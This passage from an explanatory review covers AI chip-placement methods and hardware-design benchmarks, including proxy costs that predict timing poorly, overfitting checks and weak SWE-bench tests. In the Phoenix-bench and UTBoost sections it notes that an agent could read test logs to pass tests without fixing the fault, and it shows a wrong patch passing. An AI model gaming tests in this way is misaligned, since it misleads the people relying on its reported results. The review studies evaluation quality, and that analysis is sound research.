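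The most common estimate is *half-perimeter wirelength* (HPWL). A net is a group of pins that the wiring must connect. For each net, the program finds the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height. It then adds up the results:

HPWL = sum over all nets of (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

Suppose a net has three pins at positions (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), in micrometres. The smallest rectangle containing them is 3 wide and 5 high, so the net contributes a half-perimeter of 8. Because wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, 8 micrometres is also the shortest length of wire that can connect these three pins. With four or more pins, the shortest wiring can be longer than the half-perimeter, and a real wire is longer still if it has to go around a crowded area.

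Even a perfect estimate of total wire length would be a poor predictor of chip speed, because speed depends much more on some wires than on others. For example, a program might move a memory so that one net shrinks by 10 micrometres and another grows by 6. HPWL falls by 4 micrometres, but the chip becomes slower if the second net is on its slowest path.

Engineers measure timing with *slack*, which is how long before its deadline a signal arrives. Late signals have negative slack. *Worst negative slack* is the slack of the latest signal, and *total negative slack* is the sum of the slack of all late signals. If two signals are late, by 0.10 and 0.05 nanoseconds, the worst negative slack is −0.10 nanoseconds and the total negative slack is −0.15 nanoseconds.

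### AlphaChip's proxy cost

AlphaChip, a macro placement program that Google researchers presented in *Nature* in 2021, uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time at the centres of grid cells. A separate procedure then spreads clusters of standard cells around them, and the software calculates a proxy cost. The reward is the negative of that cost.

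Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used these weights:

proxy cost = 1.0 × wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density reflects how tightly the components are packed, and congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be. Google's public software gives density a weight of 1.0 by default, but the company's engineers recommended 0.5.

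For one AlphaChip placement of Ariane, an open-source processor, the three terms were 0.102, 0.518 and 0.973. The cost is therefore 0.102 + 0.259 + 0.487 = 0.848, and wirelength accounts for only 12% of it. The formula has no term for timing or power, so AlphaChip can improve them only indirectly, through the three quantities the formula includes. Besides this cost, the *Nature* paper reported timing, power and area, which a commercial tool had measured after global routing.

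### Six algorithms in a complete design flow

*Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChiPBench to test whether good intermediate scores lead to good chips. Its 20 circuits include processors, a graphics chip and encryption units. Older placement datasets often lacked the files needed for later steps, so the team built each circuit from its Verilog code. They ran everything through OpenROAD, a free collection of chip design tools.

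The comparison covered six algorithms. Simulated annealing makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often as it runs. WireMask-EA uses an evolutionary search, while MaskPlace and ChiPFormer use reinforcement learning. DREAMPlace moves all the components together to reduce a smooth objective function, and AutoDMP tunes DREAMPlace's settings. OpenROAD took each algorithm's macro positions, placed the standard cells and completed the layout.

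The table shows results relative to OpenROAD's own macro placer, which has a value of 1 throughout. Lower is better, and a slack value of 1.10 means 10% more lateness. Macro HPWL is HPWL calculated for the macros only.

| Algorithm | Macro HPWL | Final wirelength | Power | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.015 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
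| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.015 | 1.031 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.062 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.015 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.051 | 1.014 | 0.978 |

Five of the six algorithms beat OpenROAD on macro half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), but all six produced layouts with higher power and worse timing, measured by worst negative slack, than OpenROAD's. MaskPlace had by far the longest macro HPWL of the six but the best timing.

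*Rank correlation* puts a number on this kind of disagreement. It compares two orderings of the same items and ranges from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order), with values near 0 indicating no relationship. The table lists the algorithms from shortest to longest macro HPWL, so their ranks on that measure are 1 to 6. Their ranks for worst negative slack are 3, 2, 6, 5, 4 and 1. Spearman's version, written ρ, uses the difference d between the two ranks of each of the n items:

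ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences are 4, 0, 9, 1, 1 and 25, which add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/210 = −0.14. Kendall's τ instead compares the algorithms in pairs, of which there are 15. The two measures put 6 pairs in the same order and 9 in opposite orders, so τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.20. Both coefficients are close to zero, though six algorithms are too few for a precise estimate.

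Wang and colleagues used a third measure, Pearson correlation, which describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Chen and Han report that this correlation was −0.08 between macro HPWL and worst negative slack. Macro HPWL also predicted final wirelength poorly. Ordinary HPWL, which includes the standard cells, predicted final wirelength very well, but final wirelength correlated only weakly with either measure of slack, so a better estimate of wirelength would not solve the timing problem.

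For example, on one version of the Ariane processor, AutoDMP's layout had 17% less wire than OpenROAD's and slightly lower power and area. But its worst signal was 0.98 nanoseconds late, compared with 0.50 for OpenROAD, and its total negative slack was more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues explain that the later steps had added fewer buffers, which are gates that strengthen signals on slow wires. Leaving out buffers saves power and area but makes signals later. MaskPlace's macro HPWL was more than five times AutoDMP's, yet its worst signal was only 0.35 nanoseconds late.

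Only eight of the 20 circuits contain macros, which limits the evidence about them. But Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for standard cells. When DREAMPlace placed the cells, HPWL was 2% lower than with OpenROAD, but total negative slack was 4.7 times as large.

### AlphaChip against annealing, software and people

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, first assessed AlphaChip in 2023. The results here come from the latest version of their study, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used three open-source designs: Ariane (133 macros), a four-core BlackParrot processor (220 macros) and part of the many-core processor MemPool (324 macros). They built each design in three manufacturing technologies (45, 12 and 7 nanometres), making nine cases.

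The comparison covered AlphaChip, simulated annealing, the academic placer RePlAce, a commercial placer from Cadence and layouts by human experts. Commercial software then completed every layout through detailed routing. For annealing, 80 searches ran in parallel, and the eight best placements were periodically copied to all 80. On Ariane, each search tried about 48 million moves in roughly 11 hours, which is possible only because the proxy cost takes so little computation.

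Annealing achieved the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and a version of AlphaChip did so in the other three. The finished layouts gave a different picture, most clearly for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres:

| Placer | Proxy cost | Final wirelength (metres) | Worst negative slack (picoseconds) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −230 | −3,013 |
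| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | −230 | −1,487 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | −144 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −205 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −191 | −868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | −97 | −322 |

Of these six layouts, the human one had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while the annealing one had the best proxy cost but the worst total negative slack. Spearman's ρ between proxy cost and total negative slack is −0.83, so choosing by proxy cost would have been worse than choosing at random. This is an extreme case, as the same calculation for BlackParrot at 12 nanometres gives 0.03.

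Comparing different placers may make the proxy look worse than it is, because the human experts, RePlAce and the Cadence tool were not minimising it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared 30 placements of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all produced by AlphaChip trained from scratch and all with a proxy cost below 1.0. Kendall's τ can be converted into a success rate, since without ties the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

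| Final measurement | Kendall's τ with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 | 55% |
| Area | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 | 53% |

With 30 placements, chance alone can easily produce values of up to about 0.25 in either direction. The proxy therefore gave some information about wirelength and power, but none detectable about timing. It might still separate terrible placements from decent ones, since this sample excluded the terrible ones. But once a search has found decent placements, it needs the proxy to choose among them.

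Timing can vary widely between runs with nearly the same score. Two AlphaChip runs on this circuit ended with proxy costs of 0.964 and 0.965, but their total negative slacks were −355 and −164 nanoseconds. Among ten annealing runs, the one with the lowest proxy cost had a total negative slack of −96 nanoseconds, while the best total negative slack was −37. An engineer able to route all ten layouts could therefore choose one with much better timing than the layout with the lowest proxy cost.

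### The effect of pre-training

In pre-training, AlphaChip trains on other circuits before it starts on the target. In August 2024, Google released a version pre-trained on 20 blocks from its own AI chips. Cheng and colleagues tested this version, a version trained from scratch, and one they had pre-trained on altered copies of the target circuit.

Google's pre-training lowered the proxy cost on large circuits. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it reduced the proxy cost from 1.057 to 0.970 and final wirelength by 31%, but total negative slack got worse. On a circuit made from four copies of Ariane, training from scratch failed in three attempts, while both pre-trained versions learned to place the macros. The team's own pre-training worked less well than Google's. On the ordinary Ariane circuits, pre-training saved little time, but Google researchers had reported that training from scratch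 took five times as long.

Even with Google's pre-training, AlphaChip did not generally beat annealing. Annealing had a lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and shorter final wiring in seven, though AlphaChip often had better total negative slack. On the six BlackParrot and MemPool cases, the human layouts were better overall in five. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. Counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors, the pre-trained version used about 21,500 processor-hours for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, while annealing used about 900.

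The team also tested the only circuit that Google has made public, a 7-nanometre Ariane, and versions two and four times its size. Annealing's proxy cost was 1% to 2% lower than pre-trained AlphaChip's, and its HPWL was 12% to 14% lower. Google's files lack the timing and layout information needed for routing, so nobody can tell from this test which placements would have made better chips. Because the proxy cost is so weakly correlated with timing, a 1% to 2% difference in it is very little evidence of a difference in speed.

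### The dispute over the AlphaChip tests

In 2024 Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, published a review that checked the *Nature* results against two later studies, the first San Diego assessment and an internal Google study in which researchers claimed that well-implemented annealing outperformed AlphaChip. Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, who helped develop AlphaChip, replied that the San Diego team had not run the method properly. If so, Markov's review would also be weaker, because it relied partly on that team's results.

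Cheng and colleagues list the developers' objections and their own responses. The main technical ones are:

| Objection to the first assessment | Change in the latest version |
|---|---|
| It left out pre-training | The team used Google's pre-trained version and also pre-trained its own |
| It used too little computing | They ran 256 data-collection jobs instead of 26; the *Nature* team ran 512 |
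| Training stopped too early | They doubled training from 200 to 400 rounds and repeated failed runs |
| The circuits used outdated 45- and 12-nanometre technology | They added 7-nanometre circuits, including Google's public Ariane |
| The team rewrote parts of Google's method | Google's own program calculated all the final proxy costs |
| The Cadence placer was newer than AlphaChip | They also tested a version that predates the *Nature* paper, with similar results on Ariane |

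The team considers all of these objections resolved, which is mostly fair. They still used half as many collection jobs and GPUs as the *Nature* team, but they cite a paper by Google researchers to argue that more collection jobs speed up training without improving the result, and that eight GPUs are enough. Their AlphaChip runs also reached a better proxy cost on Google's public circuit than Google's published run, which is good evidence that they trained it correctly.

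The choice of circuits is more open to doubt. AlphaChip's developers say Google has used it in production on blocks with over 500 macros. The San Diego circuit of that size consists of four copies of one processor with identical macros, so it may not resemble Google's blocks, which aren't public. The main comparison also omits a newer option in which DREAMPlace positions the cell clusters, because the San Diego team wanted to assess the original method.

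The new tests favour the developers on one point, the value of giving AlphaChip starting positions from a commercial tool. The first assessment found that these positions reduced final wiring by up to 10%, which the developers dismissed as having no practical importance. In the latest version, final wiring on the 7-nanometre Ariane was 3% to 7% shorter without those positions.

Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* claims as of November 2025. A reproduction could settle whether AlphaChip beats annealing on Google's circuits, but it would not make the proxy cost a better guide to timing. Annealing has the same problem because it minimised the same cost. The direct evidence that the proxy cost is a poor guide to timing comes from two small sets of Ariane placements, one in each version of the assessment, but ChiPBench found a similar gap between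 scores and finished layouts with different algorithms and tools.

### A learned predictor of final timing

Stopping the design flow partway through and measuring there can narrow the gap between placement scores and finished layouts. Chen and Han tested how far the flow has to run. For each of ten ChiPBench circuits, they varied the settings of OpenROAD's macro placer to produce 20 placements, then recorded the worst negative slack at several stages. The table shows how closely the ranking of placements at each stage matched the final ranking.

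| Measurement | Average ρ with final worst negative slack | Range across circuits | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |

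The ranking after global routing was close to the final one on every circuit, and this stage takes only about four minutes longer than the one before it. Timing measured too early is not enough to predict the final ranking.

Twelve minutes is still too long for a search that makes thousands of small moves, so Chen and Han trained a neural network, PPAPlace, to predict the timing after global routing. Its inputs are a map of component density and likely wire congestion, and a graph of the connections between macros. They trained it on 5,000 DREAMPlace placements of ten circuits, with a penalty whenever it ranked two placements of the same circuit in the wrong order. The network also estimates how moving each component would change the predicted timing, so DREAMPlace can use the prediction as an additional objective.

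The average correlation (ρ) between predicted and measured timing was 0.77 on new DREAMPlace placements of five circuits absent from training, but fell to 0.61 on placements by OpenROAD's placer. The predictor had learned partly from patterns specific to DREAMPlace, so it was less accurate on layouts from a different placer.

Even 0.77 may be optimistic for an unfamiliar design, because three of the five test circuits are related to training circuits, although the other two, both versions of Ariane, still had high values of 0.81 and 0.72. But when Chen and Han repeatedly trained the predictor on nine of their ten training circuits and tested it on the tenth, Kendall's τ ranged from only 0.07 to 0.28, so the predictor ordered about 54% to 64% of pairs correctly.

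The finished layouts are better evidence because they don't depend on the predictor's accuracy. With PPAPlace's guidance and a final round of adjustments, worst negative slack after detailed routing was on average 22% smaller than with OpenROAD's placer, and total negative slack was 51% smaller. The gains were 15% and 38% on the two Ariane circuits. Re²MaP, a recent placer with hand-written rules and no learned predictor, achieved reductions of 11% and 39% across the five circuits.

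Chen and Han chose some settings by comparing results on the SweRV processor, one of the five test circuits. This is a small case of tuning to the test. It seems to have had little effect on the results, since leaving out SweRV changes the average improvement in worst negative slack only from 22% to 21%.

PPAPlace is still a proxy, and optimizing against it for too long can make the real design worse. On SweRV, predicted and real timing both improved for about 20 adjustment steps. After step 22, real timing got worse because the placement no longer resembled the training examples. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law described earlier. The software keeps the step with the best predicted timing, which helps only if the prediction also stops improving. The damage was small here, with a relative slack of 0.77 after 50 steps compared with 0.76 after 30.

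### Routing feedback during the search

*CoEvoP&R* (Chen, Karri and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the formula that DREAMPlace minimises. The model receives earlier formulas with their results and proposes a new one that combines wirelength, density, routing pressure and pin crowding, with weights that can change during placement. DREAMPlace runs every valid formula, a quick timing estimate covers selected ones, and a real router tests a smaller number. All these results guide the next proposals.

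Routing feedback made a large difference in a test on four circuits. When the search used only measurements from the placement stage, final wirelength fell by 9.4% compared with ordinary DREAMPlace, and worst negative slack improved by 0.22 nanoseconds. When the search also routed selected formulas, the gains were 20.5% and 0.64 nanoseconds. Routing every valid formula took twice as much computation, but the gains were only 12.0% and 0.32 nanoseconds. More accurate feedback should not make a search worse, so the outcome must also depend on luck or on how the search uses its results.

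Chen and colleagues also measured how well the formulas transferred. They evolved some formulas on the circuit they used for the final test and others without that circuit. They also applied the best formula from the ChiPBench circuits, unchanged, to Superblue, a group of larger circuits from a 2015 contest. All gains in the table are relative to ordinary DREAMPlace, averaged over eight circuits.

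| Test circuits | Source of the formula | Less wirelength | Less congestion | Gain in worst negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChiPBench | Same circuit | 16.9% | 36.7% | 0.70 |
| ChiPBench | Other circuits | 13.2% | 31.4% | 0.51 |
| Superblue | Same circuit | 5.4% | 23.2% | 8.2 |
| Superblue | ChiPBench circuits | 2.9% | 18.6% | 5.8 |

Roughly three quarters of the timing gain on ChiPBench remained when the search had never seen the test circuit. The other quarter came from fitting the formula to that circuit, so a tool supplier who advertised the result in the first row to other customers would overstate the gain they could expect.

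Ordinary DREAMPlace is an easy baseline to beat on timing. In Chen and Han's tests, its worst negative slack was on average 61% larger than that of OpenROAD's placer, so part of the improvement over DREAMPlace may only close that gap.

### A router specialised for one design

*GR-Evolve* (Jafri, 2026) takes specialisation further by having a coding agent rewrite the global router itself for each design. The agent starts from one of three open-source routers and repeatedly changes the code, compiles it and runs it on the target design, for up to 75 rounds, or 25 for the largest designs. The placement stays fixed, so any difference in the result comes from the router.

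Each round includes detailed routing, and the agent's first priority is the wirelength measured at the end. A router evolved for an image-compression circuit cut wirelength by 4.76% and connections between wiring layers by 59% at the global routing stage, but after detailed routing both were slightly worse than with the original router. An agent that saw only the global routing measurements would have counted this as a major success.

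The largest reduction in final wirelength was 8.72%, for a SweRV processor at 45 nanometres, but most were much smaller. Across the 15 combinations of router and design at 7 nanometres, the median reduction was 0.23% and the largest was 1.09%. In two cases, the agent found no improvement.

In each case the agent optimised and tested the router on the same design. This specialisation is legitimate because the router only has to produce that design's layout. The team can check the finished wiring for errors and discard the router afterwards.

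Testing the router on other circuits shows whether the agent has found a better routing method or only one that suits the target. A team could reuse a better method without paying for another search. Jafri relied on some reuse for the two largest designs, starting the search with routers that the agent had already evolved on smaller ones. One of these runs reduced final wirelength by 7.11% with 216 changed lines of code, but the agent kept changing the router after the transfer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the earlier designs.

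The search also measured only wirelength, the number of connections between layers and the router's running time. ChiPBench found that final wirelength predicts timing poorly, so a router that produces shorter wires could still produce a slower chip. A team that needs a fast chip would have to include timing slack in the measurements that guide the agent.

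## Results on harder and more realistic chip-design tasks

AI systems now solve almost every task in the older Verilog benchmarks, but they have done much worse on tasks closer to an engineer's daily work. Youngman and colleagues report pass rates above 95% on small modules and roughly 3% to 34% on testbenches, multi-step design and assertions (statements about a circuit that must always hold, which the simulator checks). The gap could mean that systems have overfitted the older benchmarks, but it could also mean that the newer tasks are harder. Some of the low figures are already out of date.

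### Near-perfect scores on short modules

The 156 circuits in VerilogEval average 16 lines of code and 31 logic cells. GPT-4o solved 63% of them with one attempt each. MAGE, a group of agents that writes and debugs 20 candidates per task, reached 95.9%. *ChipCraftBrain* (Eryilmaz, 2026) reports 98.7%, or 154 tasks, for the best of seven runs of a system from ChipCraftX. The worst run solved four fewer tasks, and the leading systems differ by about as much, so VerilogEval scores are no longer enough to rank them.

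A score of 154 is surprisingly high because some of the tasks are flawed. Wang, Liu and colleagues examined the tasks that every model in their test had failed, and engineers confirmed that 8 of the 156 tasks in VerilogEval's second version had faulty or incomplete descriptions. Some, for example, don't state whether a reset takes effect at once or at the next clock tick, so a designer has to guess. A system that solves 154 tasks must pass at least six of these eight. It could do so by guessing well or by revising its answers after error messages, or its developers could have built it with such tasks in mind.

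Some of ChipCraftBrain's components closely suit VerilogEval. It uses 59 detectors to recognise types of problem and add technical advice to the description. If a description mentions a Karnaugh map (a grid for simplifying logic), a dedicated solver takes over. The phrase "determine what the circuit does" triggers an agent that reads signal diagrams. These components may also help on real projects. Running the system with and without them on new tasks and industrial specifications would show how much of their benefit carries over.

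### The source of the 3% to 34% range

The low figures match results in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA benchmark known as CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and 783 remained after quality checks. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates among seven models, one of which the team ran in two modes.

| Task | Problems | Pass rates |
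|---|---|---|
| Complete a partly written circuit | 94 | 18–37% |
| Write a circuit from a specification | 78 | 20–48% |
| Modify a circuit | 56 | 30–45% |
| Improve a circuit's style or efficiency | 41 | 20–45% |
| Fix a bug | 36 | 26–53% |
| Write test inputs | 68 | 13–25% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 5–23% |
| Write code that checks a circuit's outputs | 53 | 3–11% |

The low end of the range, 3%, is the score of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the hardest kind of task, while the high end, 34%, is the average of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over all eight kinds. Neither figure measures multi-step work by an agent. CVDP includes 166 problems meant for agents, but Pinckney and colleagues gave them to models in a single turn without tools, because no open-source, general-purpose hardware agent existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 29% of them.

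Models often failed to write valid test code, even though test code uses the same language as the circuits. They also made timing mistakes in familiar algorithms. One model wrote a circuit for brick sort, which sorts a list in repeated passes, but the circuit updated its pass counter one clock cycle late. Each pass therefore took an extra cycle, and the circuit missed the specified deadline.

By April 2026, Eryilmaz had reported 94.7% on 302 CVDP problems, which cover the first five rows of the table. Eryilmaz compares this with a baseline of 33.56%, but that baseline also covers test code and assertions. Without them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages about 43%. The rest of the improvement could come from the new system's later Claude models, its retrieval of reference designs, or its ability to revise each answer up to five times after error messages. Eryilmaz calls the result pass@1, but it isn't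 comparable with a single-attempt score.

These are the company's own figures, and they leave out test code and assertions because those tasks require a commercial simulator. They suggest rapid progress in writing circuits but do not cover the weakest areas. *ACE-RTL* (2026), a paper on another agent system, argues that CVDP separates models better than VerilogEval does. That advantage will disappear for circuit writing if other systems also approach 95%.

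### Larger modules, inserted bugs and reference models

*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 modules from programming-contest sites and open-source processors. The modules average 62 lines and 439 logic cells, 14 times as many cells as those in VerilogEval. Some are standalone, some must connect smaller modules supplied in the prompt, and others are processor parts. Each answer must match a reference circuit on over 1,000 random inputs and on hand-picked cases.

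Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored 30.7% with one attempt per task, and MAGE scored 37.4%. These averages weight the three kinds of module equally, although only six are connected modules and nine are processor parts. One connected module thus moves the overall score by 5.6 points. MAGE solved only two more tasks than Opus. MAGE's score of over 95% on VerilogEval isn't directly comparable with its ChipBench score, because it used a Claude model on VerilogEval and a DeepSeek model on ChipBench.

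The researchers created 89 debugging cases by inserting errors into working circuits by hand. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 47.5% of them, well above its score for writing circuits. Giving the models recordings of the circuit's signals, which engineers commonly use to find bugs, lowered scores more often than it raised them.

The remaining 132 samples are tasks to write reference models, programs that predict a circuit's outputs so that engineers can check the Verilog against them. Each of the 44 modules has one task in Python and one in each of two hardware modelling systems, SystemC and CXXRTL. In Python, the best average was 15.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no AI model solved any of the connected modules with one attempt. Yu and colleagues conclude that AI models can handle Python's syntax but have trouble modelling how hardware behaves.

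Some of the low scores look more like faults in the evaluation than in the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.1% on writing Verilog and 0.8% on debugging, well below the much older GPT-3.5, which scored 8.2% and 10.0%. Yet Gemini equalled Claude Opus 4.5 on Python reference models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best Python average but fixed only 2.7% of the bugs. Answers in an unexpected format would explain this pattern better than a lack of skill.

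The results on processor parts also raise doubts. GPT-5 and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B each solved one of the nine parts with a single attempt, and no model solved more than two even with ten attempts. These tasks may be too hard for all the models, but missing details in the descriptions could also explain the low scores.

### Repairs to whole hardware projects

*Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Phoenix-bench, a benchmark of 511 issues from 114 hardware projects on GitHub. An agent receives an issue and the whole project, and must write a patch that makes failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. Claude Code solved 38.6% of the issues, OpenAI's Codex 38.0%, Google's Gemini CLI 37.4% and GitHub Copilot 32.7%.

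Claude Code failed on 314 issues. In 30% of these it edited no hardware files, and in another 47% it missed at least one file that the developers had changed. In the remaining 23% it reached every relevant file but wrote a wrong fix. Zou and colleagues explain that a hardware fault can travel along signals through many modules, but agents tend to stop at the file where the symptom appears. Most of the circuit design failures involved control logic, such as state machines.

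Giving Claude Code the list of files to change raised its score only to 39.9%. It solved 120 issues it had failed before but failed 113 it had previously solved. Zou and colleagues attribute the new failures largely to unnecessary or misdirected edits prompted by the list. Some results would probably have changed in a second run even without the list.

Error logs helped far more. The agent's score rose from 38.6% to 84.0% after it read the test log and revised its patch once. But the log comes from the same test that decides the score, and it can reveal the faulty line and the expected values. An agent could use these to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault, and the test code averages only 50 lines. A separate set of hidden tests would show how many of the 232 additional solutions are real repairs.

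### Physical targets and complete design flows

*Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PostEDA-Bench, a set of 145 tasks that test whether agents can finish a design that still misses its requirements after the standard tools have run. Some tasks concern power, performance and area (PPA), and others concern manufacturing rules. One task requires the agent to reduce a clock period from 212.2 picoseconds to at most 210.0. The agent can change the tools' settings or the Verilog, and it succeeds only if the design meets every target and still passes its functional tests, which are the only part of this that simulation would check.

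The best success rate was 64.6% on tasks with one PPA objective and 20.0% on tasks with several. For most single-objective tasks, the researchers found good tool settings, then changed one or more to make the design worse, so they knew a solution existed. On tasks with several objectives, some models improved one measure by making another unacceptable. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is balancing the objectives rather than knowing what each setting does.

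In the other tasks, agents repaired layouts that broke manufacturing rules, such as minimum wire widths. The best model succeeded in 95.0% of attempts when the violations were mostly artificial, but in 54.7% when real design tools had left them. With the same agent program, that model succeeded in 2.0% of attempts on the tasks with several PPA objectives. Some of the circuits came from VerilogEval and RTLLM, but memorised Verilog would help little with targets based on new tool runs.

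*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer process. They had to turn PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, into a GDS file, which describes the layout for manufacture, using commercial tools for synthesis, physical design and late corrections. The study compared three kinds of agent and four models under two timing targets, and scored design quality, the stages completed and the quality achieved for the time and money spent.

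Agents that made similar progress differed by a factor of up to 141 on the last measure. Specialised instructions helped them understand individual steps but didn't make them complete the process reliably. A major cause of failure was using commands that work only in a particular version or mode of a tool. Such failures matter to a chip company, but they don't show that an agent had overfitted a Verilog benchmark.

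### Telling difficulty from overfitting

Because harder tasks alone can lower a score, the clearest evidence of overfitting would come from new tasks that match the old ones in difficulty, written after the system's training ended. Researchers could check the match by giving both sets to engineers and calculating

excess drop = (system's old score − system's new score) − (engineers' old score − engineers' new score)

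Suppose an AI system solves 95% of the tasks in the original benchmark but 70% of those in a new set. If engineers solve 90% of both sets, the system's excess drop is 25 percentage points, which suggests overfitting. If the engineers fall from 90% to 65%, the excess drop is zero and difficulty is the better explanation. The specifications and tests must also be equally good in both sets, since flaws in the new one could affect engineers and AI systems differently.

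An easier check, which the ImageNet replication also used, is whether models keep their ranking on the new benchmark. A model that overfitted the old benchmark should fall behind models it used to beat. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected suitable scores while studying flawed tasks. The table compares VerilogEval's second version with the CVDP category for writing circuits from a specification, so the type of task stays the same.

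| Model | VerilogEval | CVDP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama 405B | 60.9% | 27.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 70B | 42.9% | 12.3% |

Every model scored much lower on CVDP than on VerilogEval, but the two rankings were nearly the same (Spearman's ρ = 0.94). Only QwQ-32B and GPT-4o-mini swapped places, and they were about three tasks apart. This is consistent with CVDP being harder for all the models and gives no sign that any one model's VerilogEval score was unusually inflated. The order would also stay the same if all six scores were inflated equally, for instance because every model had seen VerilogEval in training. The table also omits CodeV, the specialised Verilog model whose score fell most on rewritten descriptions.

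Flawed tasks explain little of the drop. Engineers confirmed flaws in five of the 77 CVDP tasks in this comparison. After the researchers corrected these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score didn't change and GPT-4o's fell by 1.3 points.

The effect of CVDP's earlier quality checks is less clear. Pinckney and colleagues report that removing poor problems raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate by 10 to 14 points in several categories, including debugging. But in their failure analysis, which appears to cover the problems before filtering, the model scored 58% on debugging, compared with 53% after it.

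The ranking of agents did change on Phoenix-bench. With GPT-5.2, a simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, solved 72.8% of SWE-benchVerified but only 14.5% of the hardware issues in Phoenix-bench. OpenHands, a more elaborate agent, fell from 69.6% to 32.3% with Qwen3-Coder. Also with GPT-5.2, OpenHands solved 33.9% of Phoenix-bench. Much of the difference between the agents therefore comes from the agent program rather than from what the models had memorised.

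The change could still reflect overfitting in the design of mini-SWE-agent, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell. SWE-bench Verified uses Python, and its median fix changes seven lines in one file, while the median fix in Phoenix-bench changes 63 lines across three files. Larger fixes were harder for Claude Code, which solved 54% of the hardware issues that needed one change in one hardware file but only 30% of those that needed at least six changes or edits to several hardware files.

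None of the studies in this section compares old tasks with new ones matched in difficulty. For VerilogEval, this comparison would require writing another 156 short tasks in the same style and running the leading systems on both sets. If a system scored 95% on the old tasks and 85% on the new ones, the difference would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. A fall to 90% would be less than twice the standard error, so detecting overfitting of that size would require more tasks.

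## Audits of coding tests and expert review of passing code

Comparing scores on old and new tasks works only if the tests in both sets pass correct answers and fail wrong ones. For software benchmarks, researchers have checked this by auditing the tests, adding stricter ones, and asking project maintainers whether they would accept code that had passed. Most of this work concerns SWE-bench and its successors.

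### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. It doesn't see the tests, which come from the project's own fix, known as the reference patch. The scoring software applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests:

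- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups. But the project's programmers usually wrote the new tests with one fix in mind. Such tests can miss faults that this fix didn't have, or fail a correct patch that works differently.

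*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong patch that passes. Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and an issue asked for it to handle missing data. One agent's patch removes missing x values and missing y values separately, then stops with an error if the two lists differ in length. Suppose the data are (1, 2), (3, 6) and a third point with neither value. Two x values and two y values remain, and the function fits a line. If the third point has only a y value, two x values and three y values remain, so the function stops with an error when it should have ignored that point. The benchmark tested only incomplete points that lacked both values, so the patch passed.

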